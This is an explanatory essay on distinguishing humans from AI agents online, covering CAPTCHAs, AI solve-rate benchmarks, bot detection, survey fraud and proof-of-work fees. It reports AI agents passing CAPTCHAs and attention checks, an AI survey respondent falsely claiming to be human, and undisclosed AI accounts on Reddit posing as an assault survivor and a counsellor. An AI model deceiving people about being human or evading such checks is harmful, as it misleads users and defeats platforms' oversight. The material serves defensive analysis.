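On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and are not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

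The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are meant to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and to finish critical systems earlier.

Web Bot Auth depends on signatures that nobody can forge. The draft's examples use Ed25519 and RSA, an older scheme, and neither is post-quantum. It is unclear from the statement whether either algorithm is affected, or whether the weaknesses involve signatures at all.

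If operators did have to switch signature schemes, Web Bot Auth would make it fairly easy. An operator publishes a new key beside the old one, then removes the old one, and keeps its reputation because its web address stays the same. The new scheme would have to be on the official list of algorithms the draft allows, and sites would need software that can check it. Hardware attestation would probably take longer to change, because its keys depend on the processor and on the manufacturer's certificates.

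## The case for tests that only humans pass, and the record of CAPTCHAs

Since the hotel owner's agents will not sign their requests, the forum could instead give every visitor a small task that is easy for people and hard for software. The task would take a reviewer a few seconds, but the owner would have to build or buy something that could do it. If that cost more than the $5 each agent brings in, the task would meet Spence's condition.

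A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is meant to be a test that only humans pass. (The Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation.) A CAPTCHA needs no law, issuer or identity document, and people can solve it anonymously. It also applies to operators who would never agree to label or sign anything.

### The reasoning behind the first CAPTCHAs

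In November 1999, the technology site Slashdot held a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) gives the poll as its first example of why a site might need to check that its visitors are people.

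"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" (2003) defines a CAPTCHA as a program that sets and marks tests that most humans can pass but "current" computer programs cannot. It argues that if the mind works mechanically, the human brain is itself a program that passes the test, so nobody can prove that no program can pass it.

Von Ahn and colleagues borrowed an approach from cryptography. Nobody has proved that factoring very large numbers is hard, but experts have tried for decades without finding a fast method, and cryptographers accept that as a basis for codes. The designer of a CAPTCHA likewise starts from a task that AI researchers agree software cannot yet do, such as reading distorted words, and shows that any program able to pass the test could also do the task. A site can tell people from software as long as the test holds, and if somebody breaks it, AI researchers have the solution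 to a problem they cared about. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a "win-win situation", though a site that relied on the test gains nothing when somebody breaks it.

They also expected programs to learn to pass the tests, and thought sites could live with it. An encrypted message may have to stay secret for years, but a visitor must answer a CAPTCHA within moments, so a program written next year cannot pass today's test. Once a program can solve one kind of puzzle, the site can switch to another, and until it does, it can require each visitor to solve more puzzles. If the best program solves a puzzle 10% of the time, it will solve two in a row 1% of the time.

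### From distorted text to image grids

The search engine AltaVista built the first practical test, which asked people to read slightly distorted characters before registering a web page. Yahoo! later used a design by von Ahn's group to keep bots from opening free email accounts.

Distorted text held up for about a decade, largely because sites could keep changing it. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) tested a program designed to solve puzzles from reCAPTCHA, which supplied them to many sites. The program solved 30% of the puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from December 2009, while people solved 75% to 90%. By late January 2010, reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles again. Being able to change the puzzles gave sites an advantage that attackers usually have in computer security, where they keep producing new variants that defenders have to recognise.

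Machine vision eventually overcame the human advantage. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 people, each paid to solve ten CAPTCHAs online, with published results for bots. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were 50% to 84% accurate, while bots took less than a second and were 99.8% accurate.

By then, sites had moved on to pictures, asking people to click every square that contained, say, a traffic light. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) lists solvers' success rates on reCAPTCHA's version. A 2016 solver reached 70.8% and a 2020 solver 83.3%, and by 2024 one could solve nearly all the puzzles that involve sorting separate pictures.

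Google, which owns reCAPTCHA, had already begun to rely less on puzzles. In the 2014 version, many visitors only have to tick a box. A 2018 version shows no puzzle, scores visitors' behaviour in the background and lets the site decide how to handle low scores. This is a form of behavioural detection rather than a test of what a visitor can do. Many sites have still kept the puzzles, because they are easy to add and give a visible check.

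### Solvers for hire

An operator whose software cannot solve a CAPTCHA can pay a person to do it. Over about five months, Motoyama and colleagues bought solutions from eight services that did this. Most of the services got 86% to 89% of puzzles right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. The researchers estimated that the industry could solve about a million CAPTCHAs a day.

Pay for solving CAPTCHAs fell quickly, because the work needed no skill and employers could move it to wherever wages were lowest. Advertisements in 2007 offered workers as much as $10 per 1,000 puzzles. The usual rate was $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and 75 cents in 2010, when some workers earned only 50 cents. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per 1,000.

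Cheap labour also undercut software. By Motoyama and colleagues' calculation, a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of puzzles would need about 20 million successes to beat workers paid 50 cents per 1,000, and the site would probably change its puzzles first. Workers adapted quickly to new puzzles. In December 2009 Microsoft began using a test in which people pick out cats from dogs, and five weeks later one service was selling solutions at $4 per 1,000, though it got only 46.5% of them right.

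Motoyama and colleagues still considered CAPTCHAs useful as a small tax on each account, which works against operators who earn very little from each one. A spammer who earned a thousandth of a cent per message would have to send about 100 messages from a new email account to recover the 0.1 cents paid to open it. If the email provider closed the account before then, the spammer would lose money. The CAPTCHA also let the provider save more intrusive checks, such as a text message to the user's phone, for accounts that looked suspicious.

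The tax is far too small to deter the hotel owner. At $1 per 1,000 solutions, the forum would have to set 5,000 puzzles per account to cost the owner $5. At 14 seconds each, those puzzles would take an honest reviewer more than 19 hours. The owner needs only ten accounts and could personally solve one puzzle for each in a few minutes.

### What the tests cost people

*Dazed & Confused* (2023) studied more than 3,600 people over 13 months as they used reCAPTCHA's second version while creating accounts or recovering passwords. Participants found the tick box easy and the image puzzles annoying. The study estimates that people worldwide have spent 819 million hours on this version across 512 billion sessions, and values that time at $6.1 billion.

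That comes to about six seconds and 1.2 cents a session, roughly 12 times the cheapest service's price for a solution in 2010. A puzzle can keep the hotel owner out only if it costs the owner more than it costs a reviewer, but with paid solvers it costs the owner less.

Even simple tests can also drive away a substantial number of customers, according to earlier researchers quoted by Motoyama and colleagues.

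Some disabled people cannot pass certain CAPTCHAs at all. A blind visitor, for example, cannot solve a picture puzzle however long they try. Von Ahn and colleagues noted in 2003 that colour-blind people might fail tests that depend on telling colours apart, and that a person's first language could matter too. Sites often offer a spoken alternative, but they cannot check who needs it, so an AI agent's operator can choose it as well, which makes the test only as strong as the easier version.

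### What AI agents can solve now

Older solvers were each built for one kind of puzzle, but an AI agent that can look at a screen, click and type can attempt any kind. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 20 modern types in May 2025. The best agent solved 40.0% of the puzzles, while people solved 93.3%. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 new puzzles of the same 20 types. Three commercial models, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved between 49.4% and 69.2%, while two human testers solved 94.1%. Part of the improvement may come from differences in the software the two studies used to control the browser.

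*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) found higher solve rates in June 2026 on ten types of puzzle. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the three strongest models solved.

| Model | Ten types, on a plain page | Harder versions of five types | Eight types, only the answer checked | The same eight, solving process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
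| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 24.0 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 26.3 |

All three read every distorted text correctly. The last column counts an answer only if the recorded clicks and drags fit the way a person would have to solve the puzzle. This requirement stopped Opus 4.6 most of the time, even when its answer was right. A site would also need to know how many people such a check rejects, since someone using a keyboard or an eye tracker produces different input records from someone using a mouse. Real sites may be harder for agents than this benchmark because they run other bot detection alongside the puzzle, but AI companies have since released stronger models than those tested.

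### New puzzles for the remaining gaps

Defenders have responded by looking for tasks that agents still do poorly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, found that models could already solve recognition puzzles at about the cost and speed of a person, but struggled to count objects or click on exact spots. They redesigned an animal-selection puzzle to require both skills, and the success rate of leading models fell from over 95% to 0%.

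*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) introduced 27 new types of puzzle, such as folding a box in one's head or counting holes. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. A program generates almost all of the puzzles, so a site can always show a new one.

The low rates partly reflect how Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a trial batch, so every type in the set was hard for at least one model of early 2026. This does not show how long they will stay hard.

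A test that AI usually fails can still be cheap to pass. Liu and colleagues stress that GPT-5.2 cost about $3,100 to run, more than $100 for each puzzle it solved. But Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles for $6.50 and solved about 3%, or less than 50 cents per success. The hotel owner would still make a profit at that price unless the forum limited the number of attempts. Paid workers would probably be cheaper still, since people solve these puzzles easily. Even on older puzzles, two AI solvers in Salman and Bicakci's comparison cost between $24 and $130 per 1,000, far more than the cheapest human service charged in 2010.

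*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tests a puzzle that hides its answer in movement. Each puzzle is a three-second video of drifting dots. A single frame looks like noise, but when the video plays, people see a word, an object or a walking figure, because its dots move differently from those around it. People picked the right answer from six options 99.6% of the time, while the best agent did so 16.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Agents did better when the moving background was removed, so the camouflage was the main obstacle. The paper presents the result as a gap in current agents and does not claim that machines will never close it.

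### Why a signal based on ability expires

People's ability to read letters or follow moving dots hardly changes, while software keeps improving. Solving a puzzle therefore takes a reviewer as much effort as ever, but takes an operator less and less. Cryptographers face a similar problem as computers get faster, but they can use a longer key, and computers do nearly all the extra work. Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that a CAPTCHA has no equivalent of key length. The closest substitute is to set more puzzles, which makes more work for people.

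The table shows how fast that work grows, assuming that every puzzle is an independent attempt. The first row uses the rates for the moving dots, the second uses those from *CaptchaArena*, and the third is hypothetical.

| People solve | Best machine solves | Test the site sets | People who pass | Machine attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 16.8% | 4 puzzles, no mistakes | 98% | Under 0.1% |
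| 94.1% | 69.2% | 20 puzzles, up to 3 mistakes | 97% | 9% |
| 95% | 90% | More than 250 puzzles | 97% | 9% |

At ten seconds a puzzle, the second test takes over three minutes and the third takes more than 40 minutes. Even then, a machine that passes 9% of the time needs only about 11 attempts on average. The test takes longer than an honest reviewer is willing to spend long before software solves the puzzles as well as people do.

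The way designers build CAPTCHAs also helps software catch up with people. A computer has to be able to produce the puzzles and their answers, and the same method can give software unlimited practice. After such practice, a small open-weight model went from solving 11.4% of the *CaptchaArena* puzzles to 71.7%. Frequent changes to the puzzles may not delay software for long. Salman and Bicakci simulated a year in which the defender changed its defence every month, and their solver recovered after each change.

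Designers can't keep finding new tasks forever, because a usable task must be one that almost anybody can do in seconds without training. As software learns to do the familiar tasks, the remaining ones tend to be stranger and exclude more people. A test that uses moving dots, for example, excludes blind visitors, and a spoken alternative would bring back the weakness that the dots were meant to avoid. Video selfies have the same limit, since they work only while software can't imitate a live face. Software already does better than people on some tasks, and *aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes a timed test that only AI agents can pass.

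## The case for judging accounts by their behaviour

Behavioural detection can draw on everything an account does over weeks or months, whereas a CAPTCHA tests a visitor for a few seconds, at a moment the operator can prepare for. Behavioural detection also needs no help from the operator. The hotel owner can refuse to label the ten agents, sign their requests or obtain credentials for them, but the agents still have to review the hotel, and a detector can use those reviews as evidence.

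### Spam does the same harm whoever posts it

Some supporters of this approach doubt that a site needs to know who is human. If the owner paid ten students to praise the hotel, they would mislead readers just as badly as ten agents would, and every student could hold a valid personhood credential. The agent that posts opening hours misleads nobody. A rule against reviews paid for by the business would prohibit the students' reviews but allow that agent's posts.

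Survey research offers some evidence for this view, because people who would pass a test of humanity can still be bad respondents. Researchers who pay strangers to fill in online questionnaires have often blamed bots for nonsensical answers. The psychologist Leib Litman investigated and concluded that "what looks like a bot is actually just a person", typically someone abroad with little English who wanted the money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. He also found groups that traded tips on getting into surveys, and posts selling worker accounts.

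Some platform rules are already based on how accounts behave. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that X (formerly Twitter) uses its AI system, Grok, to find accounts that beg for likes and replies, and removes them from the programme that pays creators a share of its revenue.

The argument is weaker where people come for human company or opinions. Someone who spends a month on a dating site chatting to courteous software has lost that month, even if the software never asked for money. A pollster can't use a sensible answer from an agent, because no voter holds the opinion. Such services have to work out whether an account is human from its behaviour, which is harder than judging whether it broke a rule.

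### From signals to a decision

A detector typically combines four kinds of signal. Content signals include near-identical wording across reviews, or praise that would fit any hotel. Timing signals include how often an account posts and whether it ever stops long enough for a person to sleep. Network signals include whom the account follows, who likes its posts and how quickly it gained followers. Device signals include the browser, the network address and the rhythm of typing.

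The detector combines these signals into a score. A simple detector adds points for each suspicious sign, while most modern ones learn from accounts that people have already labelled as human or bot. A random forest, for example, builds many small decision trees, each of which classifies an account using a series of tests, such as whether it posts more than 20 times a day, and then combines the trees' results. Newer detectors also use a language model to classify an account from its posts.

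The site then has to choose a threshold. Suppose the score is a reliable probability, s, that an account is a hidden agent, which depends on how common such agents are as well as on the signals. Removing an agent is worth B to the forum's readers, and removing a real member by mistake does harm L. Removal does more good than harm on average when

sB > (1 − s)L, which is the same as s > L / (B + L).

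If removing an agent gains the forum $5 (B) and removing a real member loses it $45 (L), the forum should remove an account only when it is more than 90% sure that the account is an agent. A milder response justifies a lower threshold. If the forum instead asks for a check that agents fail and that takes 50 cents' worth of a real member's time, the threshold falls to about 9%. Sites therefore often hide a post or ask for proof at a score that would not justify a ban.

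### One agent or a group

A detector can examine accounts one at a time or look for accounts that act together. Suppose the forum lists 500 hotels, and an agency sells fake reviews to 20 of them, using the same ten accounts for each. Each account might look like an ordinary keen traveller's on its own. But two unrelated members who have each reviewed 20 hotels will have an average of 0.8 hotels in common (20 × 20 / 500), while any two of the agency's accounts will have all 20 in common.

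This works less well against the hotel owner, whose ten agents need only review the same hotel, as its 40 genuine reviewers do. The forum would have to find another link, such as a shared device or a burst of reviews in one week, but innocent people can produce those too. For example, ten wedding guests may all review the hotel on the same Sunday from its Wi-Fi.

### Detectors that went out of date

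Researchers at Indiana University released the best-known early bot detector, Botometer, in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It scored Twitter accounts one at a time on how automated they looked. Stefano Cresci's 2020 review, *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, describes how operators then made their bots look more like people, detectors that judged single accounts began to miss them, and researchers turned to detecting groups of accounts that behaved suspiciously alike.

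Social scientists used Botometer to estimate how many bots were in political debates, and critics objected that they were counting people as bots. In 2020 Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested it for three months on 4,134 accounts already known to be human or automated. The scores were imprecise, especially for accounts that didn't post in English, and they changed over time, so an account could be classified as human one week and as a bot another. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) note in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, based on earlier comparisons, that detectors also often disagree about the same accounts.

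### People and detectors against bots that adapt

La Gatta and colleagues' own study, from March 2026, used bots that had learned to avoid detection. It draws on an experiment in which 225 Americans spent five days on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots. The bots were split into four campaigns, each promoting a view such as support for a 2% wealth tax. They had learned by trial and error, with rewards for winning people over and penalties for being suspended. A random forest scanned all 305 accounts at intervals and suspended suspected bots, and each campaign had spare accounts to replace any it lost. At the end of each day, participants named the accounts they thought were bots, but they never learned whether they were right.

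| Method | Accuracy | Share of flagged accounts that were bots | Share of bots flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate ready-made detector | 55.8% | 56.4% | 60.0% |
| Participants' reports, pooled | 64.5% | 67.2% | 51.3% |
| Best mix of detectors, retrained on this experiment | 77.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| The same kind of mix plus participants' reports | 79.5% | 87.1% | 67.5% |

One ready-made detector called every account a bot and was still right 51.3% of the time, so about half the accounts tested must have been bots. Against that baseline, the ready-made detectors were close to useless. Two that were trained on a collection of Twitter bots published in 2017 were right 38.5% and 51.9% of the time. Bots made up 26% of accounts on the network itself, and on a site with fewer bots, a larger share of the flagged accounts would be people.

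Retraining helped a great deal, but it required the correct answers for four-fifths of the accounts in the same experiment. A real platform would have those answers only after investigating a campaign. Pooling the reports also required knowing how accurate each participant was, which a platform could estimate only by checking some of their past reports.

The participants' main weakness was how few accounts they reported. They never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 bots, and did not improve over the five days. Their reports were more informative when more than one participant suspected the same account. Of the accounts with one report, 47% were bots, compared with 63% of those with two. Combining people with detectors helped because they tended to suspect different accounts, but adding people to the retrained detectors raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. Even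 the most accurate combination missed about a third of the bots.

Only 86 of the 225 participants were active, so the numbers are rough. The bots mainly posted, liked and followed, so the results may not carry over to agents that argue with people.

### Four months on a debating forum

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to comment on 1,061 posts in the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without disclosing that they were AI. A researcher reviewed each comment before it was posted. The forum has almost four million members, who invite others to argue against their opinions and award a "delta" to whoever changes their mind. Its rules ban undisclosed AI content.

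*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports in its abstract that, in the 478 discussions that were not later deleted, AI comments written from the post alone earned a delta 17% of the time. The rate was 18% for AI comments that also drew on a guess at the poster's age, sex and politics, 9% for those in the forum's own style, and 3% for human comments. The Decoder gives totals of 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%, which is lower but still well above the human rate.

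The researchers reported that no member ever said they suspected AI had written the comments. That finding covers only human readers, and Reddit's automatic filters may have caught some of the accounts. But the accounts also gathered more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, so a detector that used reputation as a sign of trustworthiness would have rated them more favourably.

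The unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit is a difficult case for judging accounts by behaviour alone, because the comments were on topic and people found them persuasive. Readers could not tell from the comments that the identities were invented. The accounts posed as, among others, a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. A rule against inventing a life story would cover this, but the moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them. Reddit then made legal demands. The university stood by its approval of the study and gave the principal investigator a warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports.

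### Survey answers from nobody

Online surveys have long included trick questions to weed out bots and careless people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent and gave it 20 standard attention checks 300 times each. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was an AI, it typed 17 every time.

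Westwood also looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. Someone would first have to get them into the polling company's panel, and panels that recruit by random telephone or postal sampling are probably immune.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's alarm is excessive and that he and others conflate several distinct risks. However, one of the team works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

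A larger test in October 2026 supports parts of both positions. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person. The researchers discarded some tests because they wrongly flagged more than 16% of these people. They kept five, which used typing patterns, reactions to instructions that only software would read, knowledge that few people have, and reCAPTCHA's background score. Together, the five wrongly flagged 2.4% of the people. At that rate, they would wrongly flag 19 of the review forum's 800 human members.

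The same five tests detected every commercial agent working alone, and all six agents that outside experts had designed without knowing what the tests were. Agents did better when a person helped them, and one of the three commercial products then went undetected a third of the time. Across seven survey platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's MTurk. Some of these respondents may be people who pasted in text from elsewhere.

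The tests worked because they examined how respondents behaved as well as what they answered. Any capable model could give plausible answers, as Westwood's agent did, but typing like a person was harder. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests, because the only agent that evaded every test had a designer who knew them all and could practise.

### What X did in 2026

X has fought AI-written replies in public for much of the year. In July it removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply automatically, and it posted updates for 24 hours as the spam changed in response (Montti, 2026, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*). Many of the replies were bland and agreeable and broke no obvious rule of conduct. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, justified the purge by saying X's value lies in "providing an authentic pulse on humanity" (The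 News International, 2026, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*), which is an objection to who was speaking, regardless of what they said.

*X Is Fighting an AI Bot Problem* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that real users have suffered too. One post by the investor Paul Graham drew 59 replies, and X hid 34 of them as possible spam. After Graham pointed this out, Bier looked into it and said that 95% of the hidden replies came from bots. If he was right, about two of them came from people. X has not explained how Bier identified the bots.

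In October X began sending a "liveness check" to accounts whose activity looks automated. The account holder has to record a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, and X plans to accept a wave at the camera as well (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). This follows the logic of the 9% threshold, since only suspected accounts are checked and a real person flagged by mistake loses a minute instead of an account. But a bot's operator can pass the check too. Face ID only confirms to an app that the phone's owner is present, so it can't rule out that the same person is passing the check for nine other accounts, or show that a person writes the posts.

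X is also testing labels that its own systems apply to AI-generated posts. At an industry event in November, its head of brand safety showed versions that explain why X flagged a post and how its creator used AI. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that creators can dispute a label and that X hopes to use their feedback to improve its detection. Unlike the labels in Article 50, these don't depend on an honest operator. The appeals still depend partly on honesty, because people who have hidden their use of AI can just as easily dispute a correct label, and X would be training its detector on their feedback too.

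### What it costs to stay hidden

Detection limits even the agents that are never caught. To stay hidden, they must act slowly, vary what they do and keep apart from one another, and each of these reduces what an operator can do with them.

Suppose the forum's 800 human members each post one review a week. If its 80 hidden agents each posted 50 a day, they would write 28,000 reviews a week, 97% of all reviews from unlabelled accounts. A crude limit on posting speed that held each agent to one review a week would cut their share to 9%, and the forum would not need to identify any of them.

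Operators can open more accounts to make up the volume, but each one costs money. If an account costs K to set up, posts r reviews a week and lasts T weeks before the forum removes it, each review costs K / (rT). Suppose K is $4 and the agency sells reviews for $1. An account that posts 50 reviews a day for a week produces them for about a cent each. An account that posts one a week for eight weeks produces them for 50 cents each, and the agency still makes a profit. If the forum removes that account after three weeks, each review costs $1.33, and the agency loses money on every sale.

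X's July purge seems to have had this kind of effect. Some of the accounts had been replying to popular posts to earn cryptocurrency tokens from marketing schemes. Ngugi reports that this activity fell sharply after the purge. One of the schemes, Cookie DAO, shut down its platform, and another moved to ordinary influencer marketing.

Zhang and colleagues measured the time and money that survey agents use. The agent that no test caught took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. By Spence's condition, the tests separate people from agents run for the payment, and would continue to do so until the running cost fell below $1. The tests would not stop somebody who wanted to change a poll, because the 52 fake respondents in Westwood's worst case would cost only $324 in total.

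The hotel owner is in between. Ten reviews are too few for a speed limit to matter, but ten in one week would look suspicious, so suppose the owner spreads them over ten months. If five real guests a month also post reviews, still averaging 3.0 stars, the hotel ends up with 90 genuine reviews and ten false ones. Its average is then 3.2 stars instead of the 3.4 it would have reached in a week, so spreading out the false reviews halves the owner's gain.

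## The case for fees, computing work and deposits

Bans and speed limits raise the cost of running a hidden agent, but only once a detector has evidence to act on. Some economists would rather charge everyone upfront. Bill Gates once suggested charging postage of a penny or less per email. Someone who writes a few messages a day would hardly notice the charge, but a spammer who sends millions could not afford it. Senders would not have to prove who they are or that they are human.

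On the review forum, the agency that sells fake reviews for $1 each spends $4 on each account and posts eight reviews from it, so each review costs 50 cents. If the forum charged $5 to open an account, each review would cost the agency $1.13 and it would lose money on every sale. But ordinary reviewers would not pay $5. Most work on fees has tried to find a charge that makes fake reviews unprofitable without driving away ordinary reviewers.

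### Postage paid in computing time

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that, instead of charging a fee, a recipient should accept an email only after the sender's computer has finished a moderately hard calculation. The best-known version is hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently. The sender's computer puts the recipient's address, the time and a counter through a hash function, changing the counter until the result starts with a set number of zeros. Getting twenty binary zeros takes about a million tries on average, but the recipient can check the answer with one. Because the address and time are part of the puzzle, a spammer can't use the same answer twice.

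Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They put the cost of running a computer at no more than $1 a day and assumed that a spammer would want another $1 a day in profit from each machine. At 0.1 cents per email, the highest price they thought realistic, each machine would have to send 2,000 emails a day to earn that $2. A puzzle that took 43 seconds would limit it to that number.

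Spammers also use other people's computers, which they infect with viruses and run for free. Laurie and Clayton estimated that if a spammer had a million infected machines, each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds, nearly six minutes, to cut spam to 1% of legitimate email.

The average computer sent only about 60 emails a day, leaving out mailing lists, which was below either limit. But people send email in bursts, often just after switching on their computers. Laurie and Clayton checked the logs of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the limits, applied hour by hour, would have delayed between 5% and 13% of them. Slower computers would also be at a disadvantage, since a puzzle that took a fast computer of the time ten seconds could take a handheld one an hour.

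Back objected that a sender could do the computing work only when writing to someone for the first time. Laurie replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that this might change the figures but would bring many complications, and that computing work could not be a complete solution by itself. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the scheme unusable. Camp and Liu suggested combining computing work with reputation, because more than 95% of machines that suddenly start sending email are sending spam.

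### Why better persuasion weakens a fee

A fee deters a spammer only if it is more than a message earns. Suppose each sale brings in $50. With one sale per 100,000 messages, a message earns $0.0005, which is the cost of 43 seconds of computing at Laurie and Clayton's figure of a dollar a day. With one sale per 500 messages, it earns $0.10, and a computing puzzle would have to take more than 2.4 hours to deter the spammer.

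The first of these rates is close to what spammers used to get, which Laurie and Clayton put at about three sales per 100,000 messages. They warned that more convincing spam would need harder puzzles. The second rate is hypothetical, but a language model can tailor each message to its reader and answer their doubts. AI comments on r/ChangeMyView changed people's minds several times as often as human ones did, although changing someone's mind on a forum is easier than getting them to spend $50.

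A fee of one cent per message would stop the crude spammer but still leave the persuasive one a profit of nine cents per message. It would also cost the secretary of a 200-member club $2 to message every member about a meeting.

Readers might at least take the fee as a sign that the sender thought the message worth paying for. But in an experiment with email postage reported in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006), recipients did not treat the postage as a sign of value, although senders became more selective and sent fewer messages.

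### Computing puzzles against AI crawlers

Puzzles returned in 2025, when crawlers collecting data for AI began to overwhelm small websites. The most widely discussed tool, Anubis, makes a visitor's browser solve a hashcash-style puzzle before the page loads. Puzzles seemed more likely to deter crawlers than spammers because a crawler's operator gains so little from a single page. In an early deployment on the code server of the open-source project GNOME, only about 3.2% of requests got through, according to a March 2025 report on Slashdot.

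The amount of computing the puzzle required probably had little to do with it. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated in *Anubis* (August 2025) that the default puzzle takes about 65,000 tries, and that the free server Google offers to anyone can make two million a second. Each solution admitted a visitor for a week, so six minutes of computing would have given a crawler a week's access to all of the roughly 11,500 sites he assumed were using Anubis. Most of the early crawlers had presumably not been programmed to solve puzzles, and their operators would need to do that programming only once.

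That same month, a post on a Debian mailing list mentioned news reports that scrapers had learned to do it. An administrator of kernel.org, which hosts the source code of Linux, has since reported that bots solve puzzles sixteen times harder than the default. Ryabitsev-Prime wrote that Anubis and some analysis of the requests filter out about 45% of the traffic, but around seven million bot requests a day still get through and take up about a third of the servers' capacity.

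Websites can't make the puzzles much harder. If a crawler pays a dollar a day for each machine, a puzzle that costs it one cent would take more than 14 minutes to solve, and longer on an old phone. Ormandy found that Anubis's forums were already full of complaints from people with weak devices.

Hijacked machines are also a problem again. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the criminals behind Aisuru, a network of at least 700,000 infected household devices, had begun renting out hundreds of thousands of them to services that disguise where traffic comes from, and that AI data collectors were using such services heavily. In August 2026 Magnus Viernickel, who maintains the Haskell programming language's code server, traced one flood of requests to 1.4 million addresses in about a day. Anubis had not set those visitors a puzzle because its list of known bots capitalized this one's name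 differently. Viernickel could ban the bot at once because it gave its own name, but he had more trouble with bots that claimed to be browsers.

Developers now tend to use puzzles alongside other checks. Anubis's documentation recommends combining them with stronger methods such as browser fingerprinting, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026). Cloudflare has a free service that sets puzzles requiring a lot of computing only for traffic it already finds suspicious. *NGCaptcha* (2025) adds a picture test to a puzzle that takes a browser one or two seconds. Its developers calculate that 100,000 attempts would take several days of computing. At a dollar a day, that would cost only a few dollars.

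### Badges for sale

A flat fee is the same for people with fast and slow machines. In October 2023 X began a trial in New Zealand and the Philippines that charged new accounts $1 a year to post. A fee like that would deter someone who opens 100,000 accounts to earn a few cents from each, but not the hotel owner, who gains far more than a dollar from each agent.

X, formerly Twitter, has much more experience of selling a badge. It used to give a blue tick to celebrities, journalists and other prominent users after checking who they were. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, it started selling the tick for $8 a month without that check. Within two days, an account with the name and logo of the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. The real company apologised for the confusion, and Twitter suspended sales of the badge.

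The impostor could do this because readers still took the tick to mean that Twitter had checked the account holder's identity, as it had the week before. Twitter was in effect selling its old reputation for checking identities for $8, a low price for anyone who could exploit it. Sales resumed the next month. Samyn and Rossetti (2026), in *Renting credibility*, a post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, say that scammers now exploit the confusion over what the tick means, and that the greater danger is how X's algorithm treats accounts that have one.

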